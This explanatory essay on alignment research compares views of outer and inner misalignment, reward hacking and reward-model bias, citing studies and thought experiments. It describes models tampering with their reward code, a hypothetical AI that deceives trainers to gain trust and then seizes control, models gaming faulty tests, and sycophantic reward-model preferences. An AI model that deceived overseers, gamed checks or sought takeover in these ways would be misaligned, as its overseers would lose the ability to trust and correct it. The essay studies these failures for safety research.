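Other researchers have classified tampering differently. Hubinger counted it as outer, as mentioned above, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, presents one example as a mixture of the two. In that experiment, by Denison and colleagues, training rewarded language models for minor gaming, such as sycophancy,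 and the models occasionally generalized from this to altering their own code to change their reward. The result fits Ngo's expectation, because the models had learned to game their rewards before they tampered with them.

### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah gave a short quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers to test how they use the two terms. The quiz was about an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone must approve, or "merge", before they take effect. Users describe the feature they want, the AI writes the code, and human programmers check whether it is useful. If it is, they merge it and the AI receives a reward.

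In the first scenario, the programmers judge every pull request correctly throughout training. After release, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario has the same training and judgements, but Shah adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to trick people into trusting it, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

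Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer, and almost all called the second inner. These answers conflict, because the second scenario is the same as the first but with more information. Anyone sure that the second is inner should say that the first is either inner too or impossible to classify without knowing why the AI wrote good code.

The answers would be defensible if the researchers thought the secret plan very unlikely given only the first description. One reader who took the quiz said they had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubted that this explained most of the answers, and thought people may have been responding to how each story was told. The first describes a training process and the second describes what the AI is thinking, which may bring "outer" and "inner" to mind. But most failures involve both, since training produces a bad model and the model then does something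 harmful. Shah also suggested that people may simply call deliberate deception inner. The survey was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly when they discussed it, so it is better evidence of hasty intuitions than of settled disagreement.

*Goal Misgeneralization*, on which Shah was a lead author, contains an earlier version of the story, in which an AI hacks into financial systems and bribes people to merge its code. The paper presents it as an example of goal misgeneralization, the inner kind of failure.

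Ngo's first test can't classify the failure in either scenario until someone specifies the original reward function. If it was a click on the merge button, the farms score very highly and the failure is outer. If it was a programmer's free judgement of whether the code was useful, print statements score badly and the failure is inner. Every reward given in training fits both descriptions. The farms could also count as tampering, since the AI has taken control of the people whose clicks are its reward.

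Under the test of causes, both scenarios are inner misalignment because there were no incorrect rewards. One commenter on the quiz reached the same verdict, observing that the AI was never rewarded during training for doing something its programmers didn't want.

On the third test, the answer depends on what the rewards can be based on. If they can be based only on the submitted code, the failures look inner, because the code deserved its reward and the designers had little to change. If they can also be based on activity inside the network, the designers might have penalized the secret plan in the second scenario, which makes that failure outer. The version of the test for systems that keep learning classes the failure as inner if the AI can seize control quickly, because the people who would have to correct it would already be in the farms.

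### Good outputs or good reasons

The view therefore needs a definition of good feedback. Shah considered two. The first counts feedback as good if it rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. The programmers met this standard, so the failures in both scenarios are inner. The second also requires feedback to depend on why the AI produced the output, so a good output chosen for bad reasons should get no reward. The programmers in the second scenario rewarded code that the AI had written to trick them, so the feedback was bad and the failure is outer, the opposite of what almost all the researchers answered. The first scenario becomes ambiguous because the description doesn't mention the AI's reasons.

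Ngo implies a similar definition when he remarks that researchers may one day reward networks for their internal activity as well as their actions. Failures that now count as inner would then count as outer, because researchers could have penalized the relevant activity. Ngo welcomes this shift because he thinks outer failures are easier to see and so easier to fix. The drawback is that how a failure is classified would depend on how well researchers could interpret networks at the time.

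Some experimental evidence supports taking reasons into account. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested the common assumption that if a model cheats after release, faulty rewards must have reinforced cheating during training. They used programming problems with incorrect tests, where a model could cheat by writing code that handled the incorrect test as a special case. They gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the solutions that didn't cheat, and trained models on those solutions with the encouraging prompt removed.

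GPT-4o cheated more after this training, although every solution it had learned from was honest. This is probably because the training examples included the model's reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less afterwards. But every model tested cheated more after this training than when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data.

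The final dataset held only 146 examples. The researchers used a language model to filter out cheating, and one of them also read many of the solutions and removed two or three more that the model had missed. The models in the experiment learned by imitation, not from rewards, so it is only an analogy for RLHF. One reader guessed that the effect would mostly disappear if the models were trained on the answers without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test.

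If only outputs matter, this failure is inner. But the increase could appear even on problems drawn from the same source as the training problems, so adding more varied problems isn't an obvious fix. A more natural fix is to remove the suspicious reasoning from the examples, which amounts to repairing the feedback. So if the two categories are supposed to imply different fixes, I think the definition that includes reasons works better here. Applying it to a deployed system would require knowing the system's reasons, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

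### Google DeepMind's version

Shah and colleagues largely adopt the second view's split in the 2025 DeepMind paper, calling the two failures specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming "occurs when the specification used to design the AI system is flawed", for example because the reward function or training data gives the system incentives its designers didn't want. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data "but produces undesired outputs in new situations". They summarize the difference as an incorrect specification versus an underspecified one.

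The second definition follows this view closely, but the first is broader. If a reward function is flawed on inputs that never came up in training, and the policy has learned an unintended goal that fits every reward it received, the case seems to satisfy both definitions. A strict version of the second view would call the failure inner.

The paper also returns to the pull requests, but now rewards the AI for the number that go into use. Some of the rewarded ones contain subtle faults that the human reviewers missed. The AI learns to take shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice, and later sneaks in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without them. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training inputs and flawed thinking by the model as possible reasons, and warn that the two "may not be clearly separable". In their account, a deceptive system with its own long-term goals requires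 specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and greater capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses a similar pair of terms, but it defines "goal misspecification" as giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. This is closer to the 2019 definition of outer misalignment, because a proxy can be imperfect even if training never rewards anything bad.

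### How much bad feedback is enough?

Most real failures probably involve some bad feedback and some bad generalization, so the second view needs a rule for how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. A group of DeepMind researchers once used the strictest possible rule, which counts training feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a single bad reward among a huge number would make the failure count as specification gaming, even though that reward almost certainly made no difference.

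Ngo's proposal to look for the main cause avoids that result, but there is often no single main cause. Suppose that correcting 50 rewards out of 100,000 would have prevented a failure, and that training the model on a wider range of situations would also have prevented it. A developer can use the number 50 to estimate how much work the first remedy would take, but not to decide whether the failure was outer, and nobody has proposed a principled cut-off. Shah raised this problem against both ways of separating outer from inner failures, and concluded that researchers should stop sorting failures into these two categories.

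The problem is especially serious for learned rewards. InstructGPT's reward model often mispredicted its raters' choices, so some of the scores it gave the policy were almost certainly wrong. Under the strict rule, every failure of a model trained this way would be outer, including any that would have happened with perfect scores.

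## Third view: outer and inner are steps in a plan, not types of failure

Shah advises against sorting failures into outer and inner. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that he uses the two words for two jobs within one kind of plan for building an aligned system. Shah also prefers to think about plans, but for different reasons. Alex Turner rejects this kind of plan because he thinks neither job needs doing.

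### Christiano's two steps

In Christiano's plan, developers first find an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with". They then build a system that has adopted this objective, or at least isn't optimising for anything else. Christiano calls the first step outer alignment and the second inner alignment. Many approaches to alignment don't contain these steps, so the terms don't apply to them. Christiano also doubts that the techniques that eventually work will divide neatly into outer and inner. He sees problems of outer alignment as useful mainly because they are an easier case to work on first.

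The word "objective" means different things in the two steps. In the first, it is a score that people give to a system's behaviour, while in the second it is something the system pursues when it chooses what to do. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which he meant, Christiano admitted to equivocating. A reward model is an objective in the first sense, which leaves open whether a policy could or should adopt its score as an aim.

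Christiano later told Turner that the match in the first step needn't be exact. In the situations the system can reach, the reward has to track what people want closely enough that the system can't predict where the two diverge. That is still a demanding requirement for a reward model, since a policy could learn to predict a divergence such as a steady bias towards long answers.

Christiano prefers to divide up research by how much harm a single decision can do. If a single decision can do very little harm, a good reward function is enough. The system may behave badly for a while in new situations, but its developers keep retraining it on what happens. The harder problem is a system that can do something irreversible before the next round of training. Christiano imagines one that works well except that, once in a quadrillion decisions, it starts killing people. Good average performance doesn't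 rule this out, and the failure can happen on an input that is rare but not unfamiliar.

This division rests on an assumption about the system's surroundings. Researchers who instead assume that a system will adopt whatever objective they train it on are relying on what Christiano calls a magical ingredient. They will tend to drift towards solutions that depend mostly on that ingredient.

Padding is an easy case by this standard. A padded answer wastes a minute of the reader's time, and developers who notice the fault can correct the scores and train again. An agent that deploys its own code could do serious damage before developers corrected it, even if its reward model were no worse.

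### Shah's three steps

Shah's plan begins one stage earlier:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives good feedback on any situation and action.
3. Search for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or changing the system's architecture.

The second step roughly corresponds to outer alignment and the third to inner alignment, but the boundary depends on how the first step defines good feedback. If good feedback has to take the system's reasons into account, then inspecting its internals for signs of deception belongs to the second step, although most researchers would call that work on inner alignment. The definition therefore determines whether a failure is classified as outer or inner, but someone carrying out the plan uses it only to decide what to build.

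Shah still regards the boat race as a clear outer failure and CoinRun as a clear inner one, but thinks most failures are harder to classify. Even when discussing plans, Shah would rather avoid the terms "outer" and "inner", since they seem to mislead people, as the pull-request quiz suggested. More useful topics are the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

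One commenter defended the old distinction between "outer" and "inner" for training in which feedback depends only on outward behaviour, but thought any such training was almost certainly a terrible plan and would not trust it with a dangerous system. The commenter agreed that the terms stop being meaningful once feedback also draws on a system's internal states. The distinction is therefore clearest for training like InstructGPT's, whose reward model received only a prompt and an answer.

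Shah's steps also help with InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, which the second view could not classify. In Shah's terms, Ouyang's team defined good feedback differently in training and testing, because they put helpfulness first only in training. They could correct that difference without knowing whether the raters had approved such answers or the model had generalised badly, but they would need to know more before choosing what else to fix.

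### Turner's argument

Turner objects that the two-step plan makes alignment harder than it has to be. He made the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and in a longer essay later that year, which CHAI publicised. Hubinger had already conceded part of the point. In a passage Turner's essay quotes, Hubinger says the biggest mistake in the terminology was assuming one route to alignment, in which developers first get the loss function right and then look for a model that optimises it.

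The argument has five premises.

1. **Reward changes a network, and the network needn't ever observe it.** In the update formula given earlier, the reward only sets the size of a push. Turner notes that someone could overwrite the reward function's code after each update and restore it before the next, and the trained network would be the same.

2. **What a reward strengthens depends on what the network was computing when it earned the reward.** Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are about trash and cans, so the reward strengthens those. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor.

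3. **A reward therefore need not describe the goal.** A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, though nobody cares about lifted paws for their own sake. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.

4. **Caring about evaluations of X is different from caring about X.** Imagine an AI that seeks plans which a very intelligent judge would expect to produce many diamonds. If it cares only about the judge's estimate, a plan that fools the judge is as good as one that works, and better if the estimate comes out higher. An AI that cares about diamonds has no use for a plan that merely fools the judge.

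5. **Any realistic evaluator has flaws that a capable enough system could exploit.** Turner is 95% confident of this, because the number of possible inputs is enormous, real tasks are hard to define precisely, and the system doing the searching may be superintelligent. An evaluator is also a physical thing, so a system can raise its output by altering it.

If the last two premises are right, a developer who succeeds in making a system care about an evaluator's score has created an opponent for the evaluator. The evaluator needs to be flawless only in that case, and Turner thinks it is wiser not to create the opponent. The first three premises are meant to show that developers can instead use rewards to build up the values they want directly. This requires knowing how a history of rewards turns into values, which Turner calls the main unsolved problem.

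Turner cites humans as evidence. The brain has circuitry that produces reward, but people don't live mainly to stimulate it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, and is certainly not maximising future reward. Turner contrasts him with a woman in a case published in 1986, whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. The current also gave her intense pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing the button and lost interest in her husband and children. Reward circuitry of this sort helps to produce people who love their families, even though maximising its reward would be disastrous.

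Turner estimates that this comparison provides about one bit of evidence against the outer/inner approach, enough to double the odds against it. That is modest support for the essay's claim that every plan of this kind is doomed, and brains differ from language models in many ways. The argument depends much more on the premises about how training works.

Turner agrees that, other things being equal, developers should reward good actions and penalise bad ones. He rejects the much stronger demand that a reward give sensible scores to every plan a superintelligence might think of.

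### What this means for a flawed reward model

If Turner is right, a flaw in a reward model matters only if training reinforces behaviour that exploits it. A made-up example shows how far this departs from the first view. Suppose the starting model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer two points above all the others, which are tied. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best-scoring policy multiplies the odds of the nonsensical answer by $e^{2/0.1}=e^{20}$, or about 485 million. That policy gives the answer 99.8% of the time, so the objective fails Hubinger's test badly.

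Now suppose that the training run samples 100,000 answers. The chance that the nonsense ever comes up, if its probability stays at one in a million, is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 10\%.$$

In the other 90% of runs, the flaw doesn't affect any update, so the trained policy is the same as if the reward model didn't have the flaw.

The second view uses the same fact to classify failures, whereas Turner uses it to argue that developers needn't remove every flaw. He also thinks that apparently correct rewards can do harm. In adversarial training, developers put a system in situations that tempt it to misbehave, then penalise it when it does. Suppose a system that cares about people is led to believe that someone is dying outside the laboratory, and leaves without permission to help. A penalty for leaving may weaken its concern for people as well as its tendency to disobey. This worry applies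 to the third step of Shah's plan, although Turner presents it as a possible hidden harm rather than a reason to avoid such training.

Turner tested the argument on a case he worked through with Hubinger. Turner wrote both sides of the dialogue, and Hubinger approved it as a reasonable representation. A robot runs through mazes, and a person watching through one-way glass rewards it for reaching a gold coin. The reward has a serious flaw, because a clever robot could cover the glass with a screen showing false footage. But a robot that has come to care about gold coins would have no reason to do this. In the dialogue, Hubinger agrees that, technically, the flaw doesn't matter if training has produced that robot. In practice, however, developers would need more reward data to rule out a robot that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

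The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, described earlier, poses a problem for Turner's argument. The hand presumably had no concept of raters or desire for their approval. Training still reinforced movements that happened to look like grasping from the camera's angle, because raters rewarded them.

### Keeping two steps without inner alignment

Nine days after Turner's essay, davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, accepted much of the criticism but kept a two-step plan, crediting the idea to John Wentworth. Let $J(\pi)$ be a score for the whole policy $\pi$, taking in its behaviour even in situations that training never samples, and let $J^*$ be the best possible score. The plan has these parts:

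- **Reward specification:** find a $J$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ such that any policy with $J^*-J(\pi)<\varepsilon$ is safe.
- **Adequate policy learning:** find a training process $T$ that produces such a policy with probability greater than $p$.

Together they imply that

$$\Pr_{\pi\sim T}(\pi\text{ is safe})>p.$$

This view doesn't require the policy to care about $J$. davidad points out that an exact digital copy of a reliably ethical person would be safe, even though it would have many goals of its own. Caring about $J$ also wouldn't be enough, because a policy can mean well and still be dangerously incompetent. davidad imagines an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because oxygen is corrosive, having forgotten that people breathe it.

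The margin $\varepsilon$ also fixes a weakness in the first view, which covers only the best policy even though no training run finds it. The standard for $J$ is stricter, though, because every policy that scores close to the best must also be safe.

Turner replied that some policies could very probably do harm while getting a good score from $J$. davidad agreed that this was true of most choices of $J$ and called it an outer alignment problem. So davidad counts a flaw as a fault in the specification whether or not training ever produces a policy that exploits it. This makes sense for someone who wants a proof of safety, because any flaw not ruled out leaves a gap in the proof. Turner wants training to turn out well and is willing to leave such gaps.

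The plan also needs a very good model of the world. davidad thought $J$ needed no special method for catching deception because, as in Hubinger's argument, a deceptive policy must misbehave somewhere and lose score for it. Erik Jenner objected that a policy might notice a small difference between the model and the real world, then behave well in the model and cause a catastrophe in the real world. Jenner thought it hopeless to model the world well enough to prevent this. davidad, more optimistic, guessed that a model about 1% away from reality would add only about a 1% chance of failure, but was not sure this was exactly right as a theorem.

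An ordinary reward model is far from being $J$. It scores one answer at a time and contains no explicit account of what happens after someone acts on the answer. davidad acknowledges that guarantees about $J$ need a formal model of the world, and that this rules out the usual end-to-end reinforcement learning without one. The developers of chatbots like InstructGPT were not following this plan, so it is more useful as a standard for future systems than as a diagnosis of theirs.

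### Can training find the flaw anyway?

Several critics doubted that a policy's own values would protect it from flaws in its reward. One argued that once a system understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing actions for their likely reward than by trying to do the task. Training selects for higher reward, so it should gradually produce reward-seekers.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that care about fitness as such. Training also misses many large rewards. Turner imagines that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, could earn an enormous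 bonus for one exact sequence of 300 actions, which it would be very unlikely to stumble on. Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy assume much more thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

These answers are convincing for flaws far from anything the policy normally does, but padding is different. If a reward model gives a little extra for every sentence, the policy's ordinary answers already include some that are slightly too long. Those get a slightly higher reward, so each update makes such answers more common. The policy doesn't need to know that a reward model exists. Rare flaws also become easier to find as training goes on. In the example above, we would expect ten million answers to include the nonsense about ten times even if its probability never rose, and each reward for it would raise that probability.

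So Turner has good reason to say that an unexploited flaw is harmless, but the argument gives no general reason to expect flaws to stay unexploited. Whether they do depends on how close they are to the policy's usual behaviour and how long training continues.

Some readers accepted the comparison with a chisel but drew less hopeful conclusions from it. One thought it made alignment harder, because developers have even less control over a system's values if they can't set them through the reward. Another argued that improving the reward, for instance by basing it partly on activity inside the network, is one of the few ways developers can produce good values. Turner replied that he has little idea how to improve a reward so that the resulting values improve too. But if developers can't predict how a reward's flaws will affect those values, they also have a reason to prefer a reward with fewer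 flaws.

Turner revised part of his position in December 2025. He still holds that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. But he withdrew his argument that an AI would be unlikely to seek reward because it would form other values before learning what reward was, much as people become attached to friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. OpenAI has begun to test whether models side with their grader against users and developers.

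He also complained that people use "reward hacking" both for pursuing the reward signal itself and for finding an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) instead distinguishes "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other, and they need different remedies. GPT-4o's increased cheating after training on honest solutions was task gaming that no faulty reward had reinforced. If a reward model biased towards length teaches a chatbot to pad its answers, the chatbot is exploiting a misspecified reward without gaming a task, at least when its user hasn't asked it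 to be brief.

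## Whether a reward model's own mistakes count as outer or inner

When a reward model wrongly scores longer answers as more thorough and a chatbot learns to pad its answers, the failure can look like outer or inner misalignment, because the reward model is itself a trained network.

*Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (what they train a system on) and the revealed objective (what the system's behaviour points to). A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. RLHF first trains a reward model, then trains a policy on its scores. Those scores are the reward model's revealed objective and the policy's design objective, so a wrong score is an inner failure for the reward model and an outer failure for the policy.

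Hubinger's assessment of reward modelling also covers the reward model under both outer and inner alignment. Hubinger makes outer alignment depend on the reward model's correctness, and asks under inner alignment whether people who inspect the networks can prevent deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in "either the reward model or the agent".

### Two errors in one score

Let $u(y)$ be the value of an answer $y$ by the intended goal, $h(y)$ the value that raters would give it, and $r_\theta(y)$ the reward model's score. The total gap splits into two parts:

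$$r_\theta(y)-u(y)=\underbrace{\big[h(y)-u(y)\big]}_{\text{rater error}}+\underbrace{\big[r_\theta(y)-h(y)\big]}_{\text{reward-model error}}.$$

The subtraction makes sense only if all three numbers are on the same scale. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so in practice one can compare errors only between answers to the same prompt. This invented example assumes a common scale. Answer A is plain and correct. Answer B reads well but contains a mistake that raters miss. Answer C is nonsense that any rater would reject, but the reward model scores it highly.

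| Answer | Intended goal | Raters | Reward model | Rater error | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 7 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | +8 |

A policy that maximises the score picks C, which is worth 1 by the intended goal. If the developers correct the reward model so that it agrees with the raters about everything, and then train again, the policy picks B, which is worth 2. This removes the larger of the two errors but recovers only one of the five points they were losing. Improving the raters alone would recover nothing, because C would still have the top score.

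A policy that chose among the three answers at random would average 3, so training on even the corrected reward model does harm here. A KL penalty reduces the harm. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta=1$, the best policy averages 1.3 before the correction and 3.1 after it, only slightly above the starting model's 3.

The two errors can also cancel. If the reward model had mistakenly given B a score of 5, removing C would have left A with the highest score, and the policy would have given the best answer. Making the reward model agree more closely with the raters would then have made the policy worse.

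### How each view classifies B and C

B is easier to classify. Raters approve of it and the reward model has learned their approval correctly, so the objective is wrong whether it is the reward model's scores or the raters' judgement. How to classify C depends on which of these is the objective and, if it is the raters' judgement, on whether C came up while the policy was training.

| View | B, once C is corrected | C, if the objective is the trained reward model | C, if the objective is the raters' judgement |
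|---|---|---|---|
| First: is the best-scoring policy bad? | Outer | Outer | Not outer; the reward model failed to learn the objective |
| Second: did training reward bad behaviour? | Outer if training rewarded B, otherwise inner | Outer if training rewarded C, otherwise inner | The same |
| Third: steps in a plan | No label; work on the objective | No label; work on the objective | The same |

The first view gives opposite answers about C because each reading has a different best policy. The best policy gives C according to the scores but B according to the raters' judgement, so a policy that gives C falls short only on the second reading. Calling that shortfall "inner" would be misleading, though, because the policy did exactly what its rewards encouraged, and the reward model was the network that generalised badly.

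The second view avoids this ambiguity by looking at the rewards that the policy received. A 9 for nonsense is bad feedback, whatever caused it. But "training" could now mean the reward model's training or the policy's. C was probably missing from the comparisons used to train the reward model, which would explain the bad score, but it may have come up often while the policy was training. The mistake is therefore an inner failure when judged by the reward model's training, where the feedback was good, and an outer failure when judged by the policy's.

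If C never came up in the policy's training either, its score of 9 had no effect on that training. A policy that gives C after release must have learned to do so from something else, perhaps from other answers that the reward model overrated (outer) or from sound rewards that it generalised badly (inner). The score does matter if the developers keep using the reward model after release. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. It then selects C whenever C is among the $n$, even though no update reinforced C. The second view ignores scores that weren't used in training because they can't affect the policy, but that reason doesn't cover best-of-$n$ sampling, where such a score can still determine which answer is given.

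On the third view, Christiano would count both errors as unfinished work on the first of his two steps. Turner would add that C is harmless until training reinforces it, while davidad would call C a fault in the specification whether or not training reinforces it.

The literature does not settle which reading of "objective" is right. Langosco and colleagues count a designer's proxy that works in training but fails elsewhere as reward misspecification, and they note that the result can resemble goal misgeneralization. C fits that description if fitting a reward model counts as specifying a proxy. A forum post, *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, treats the classification as a choice. People expect a narrow AI to learn for itself that it shouldn't kidnap anyone, so they hold the training process responsible if it kidnaps someone, but they would expect a general AI's reward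 to cover kidnapping. The post recommends stating in advance how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process. With a learned reward, one also has to state whether the reward model's own training counts as part of the reward function or the training process.

Learned rewards have the practical advantage of making some failures easier to diagnose. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart in particular cases. Its example is a language model, trained to be harmless, that gives a detailed harmful answer which would seemingly have earned a low reward. When the reward is a network, an investigator can run it on the answer to check the score. Asking raters about the same answer then shows how much of the gap between the answer and human preference comes from the reward model's error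 and how much from the policy's.

### An experiment without rater error

In an early systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) removed rater error. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known reward function, which the researchers treated as the true reward and used in place of human raters to decide which of two robot runs was better. They trained a small reward network on 52,326 such comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

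| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers also checked whether the reinforcement learning was at fault. If it had failed to find a good policy, the policy trained on the true reward should have scored higher on the learned reward. It scored lower in all three tasks. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward, which reliably fed the person, scored 124. The policies trained on the learned reward were succeeding at the wrong task, as C does in the example.

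In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the data, so the arm learned to fold up and spin.

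Tien and colleagues distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization because work such as CoinRun assumes the true reward is present throughout training. In CoinRun the policy fails despite a correct reward, whereas in their result the reward itself was wrong. The failure is therefore outer with respect to the policy. The reward network's own failure still closely resembles CoinRun's, since its training data always showed the mouth being approached from the front, just as CoinRun's training levels always placed the coin to the right.

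Rater error and reward-model error are separate terms in the sum, but rater error can cause reward-model error. When the researchers added simulated noise to the preferences, the policies became much worse, although with two kinds of noise the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high as with perfect preferences. Hiding information from the reward model had a similar effect. When the reward model in the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

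The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and a formula generated the comparisons. They show that a reward model can fail badly even without rater error, but not how often this happens with language models.

### What current reward models wrongly favour

For language models, identifying a reward model's mistakes requires human judgments. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in a single feature, such as length or jargon. They had four reward models choose between the answers, and compared each choice with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. Because people and reward models judged the same pairs, a disagreement is reward-model error, apart from noise in the votes.

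The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. They preferred answers that made many general claims, or used needless technical terms, much more often than people did. They disagreed on lists and bullet points only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. If designers think chatbots use too many lists, the error comes mostly from the human raters. Across the features, the presence of a bias had a mild negative correlation with human choices ($-0.12$) and a moderate positive one with the reward models' choices ($+0.36$).

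The training data suggests how this happened. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because answers with jargon tended to be better in other ways. People shown the jargon by itself didn't want it. The comparisons didn't record why a rater had chosen an answer, and the reward models learned a strong preference for jargon from a slight imbalance in the data.

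Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major benchmark. To measure length bias, they took school mathematics problems and generated a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer to each. A sound reward model should prefer the short correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the long correct answer to the wrong one. An older model favoured long answers, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

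All five reward models also favoured confident answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise get right, they preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The order of options in a list also affected scores.

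Fein and colleagues compared reward-model scores with correct answers, so their results combine the raters' errors with the reward model's own. Raters may well like confident answers too, in which case part of the bias toward confidence comes from them. Tests that use human choices as the standard can separate the two sources. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes one such test, built from real votes in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer. A reward model that picks the longer answer in these cases departs from its raters' preferences.

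### Why accuracy tests miss these mistakes

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. This measure can mislead. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers as raters would, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, but a policy that maximises its score gives the worst answer every time.

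In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and tested the others as proxies for it. More accurate proxies still generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning (1 would be a perfect match). But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

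Later work supports both halves of this finding. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark on which a reward model must find the one correct answer among four. Scores on it closely tracked best-of-$n$ results but were a weaker guide to reinforcement learning results, which could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two language-model judges that had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's general abilities collapsed.

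One explanation is that the benchmark tests the reward model on the wrong answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, which may look nothing like the answers in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues tried building test sets from answers by the model they were about to train, and found no consistent gain. This doesn't refute the explanation, because those answers came from the policy before training had changed it. The three-answer example shows the problem, since that reward model would get a perfect score for agreeing with its raters on a test set containing only A and B.

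Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved a general version of this for attempts to remove a bias. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction, test data and true reward, and varied only the policy's starting point. In one case the correction worked. In another it worked but strengthened a different bias. In the remaining two it made matters worse, either by shifting the policy onto another bias or by overcorrecting. Any score computed from the test data is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to look at what the policies write before and after the correction, and measure biases other than the targeted one.

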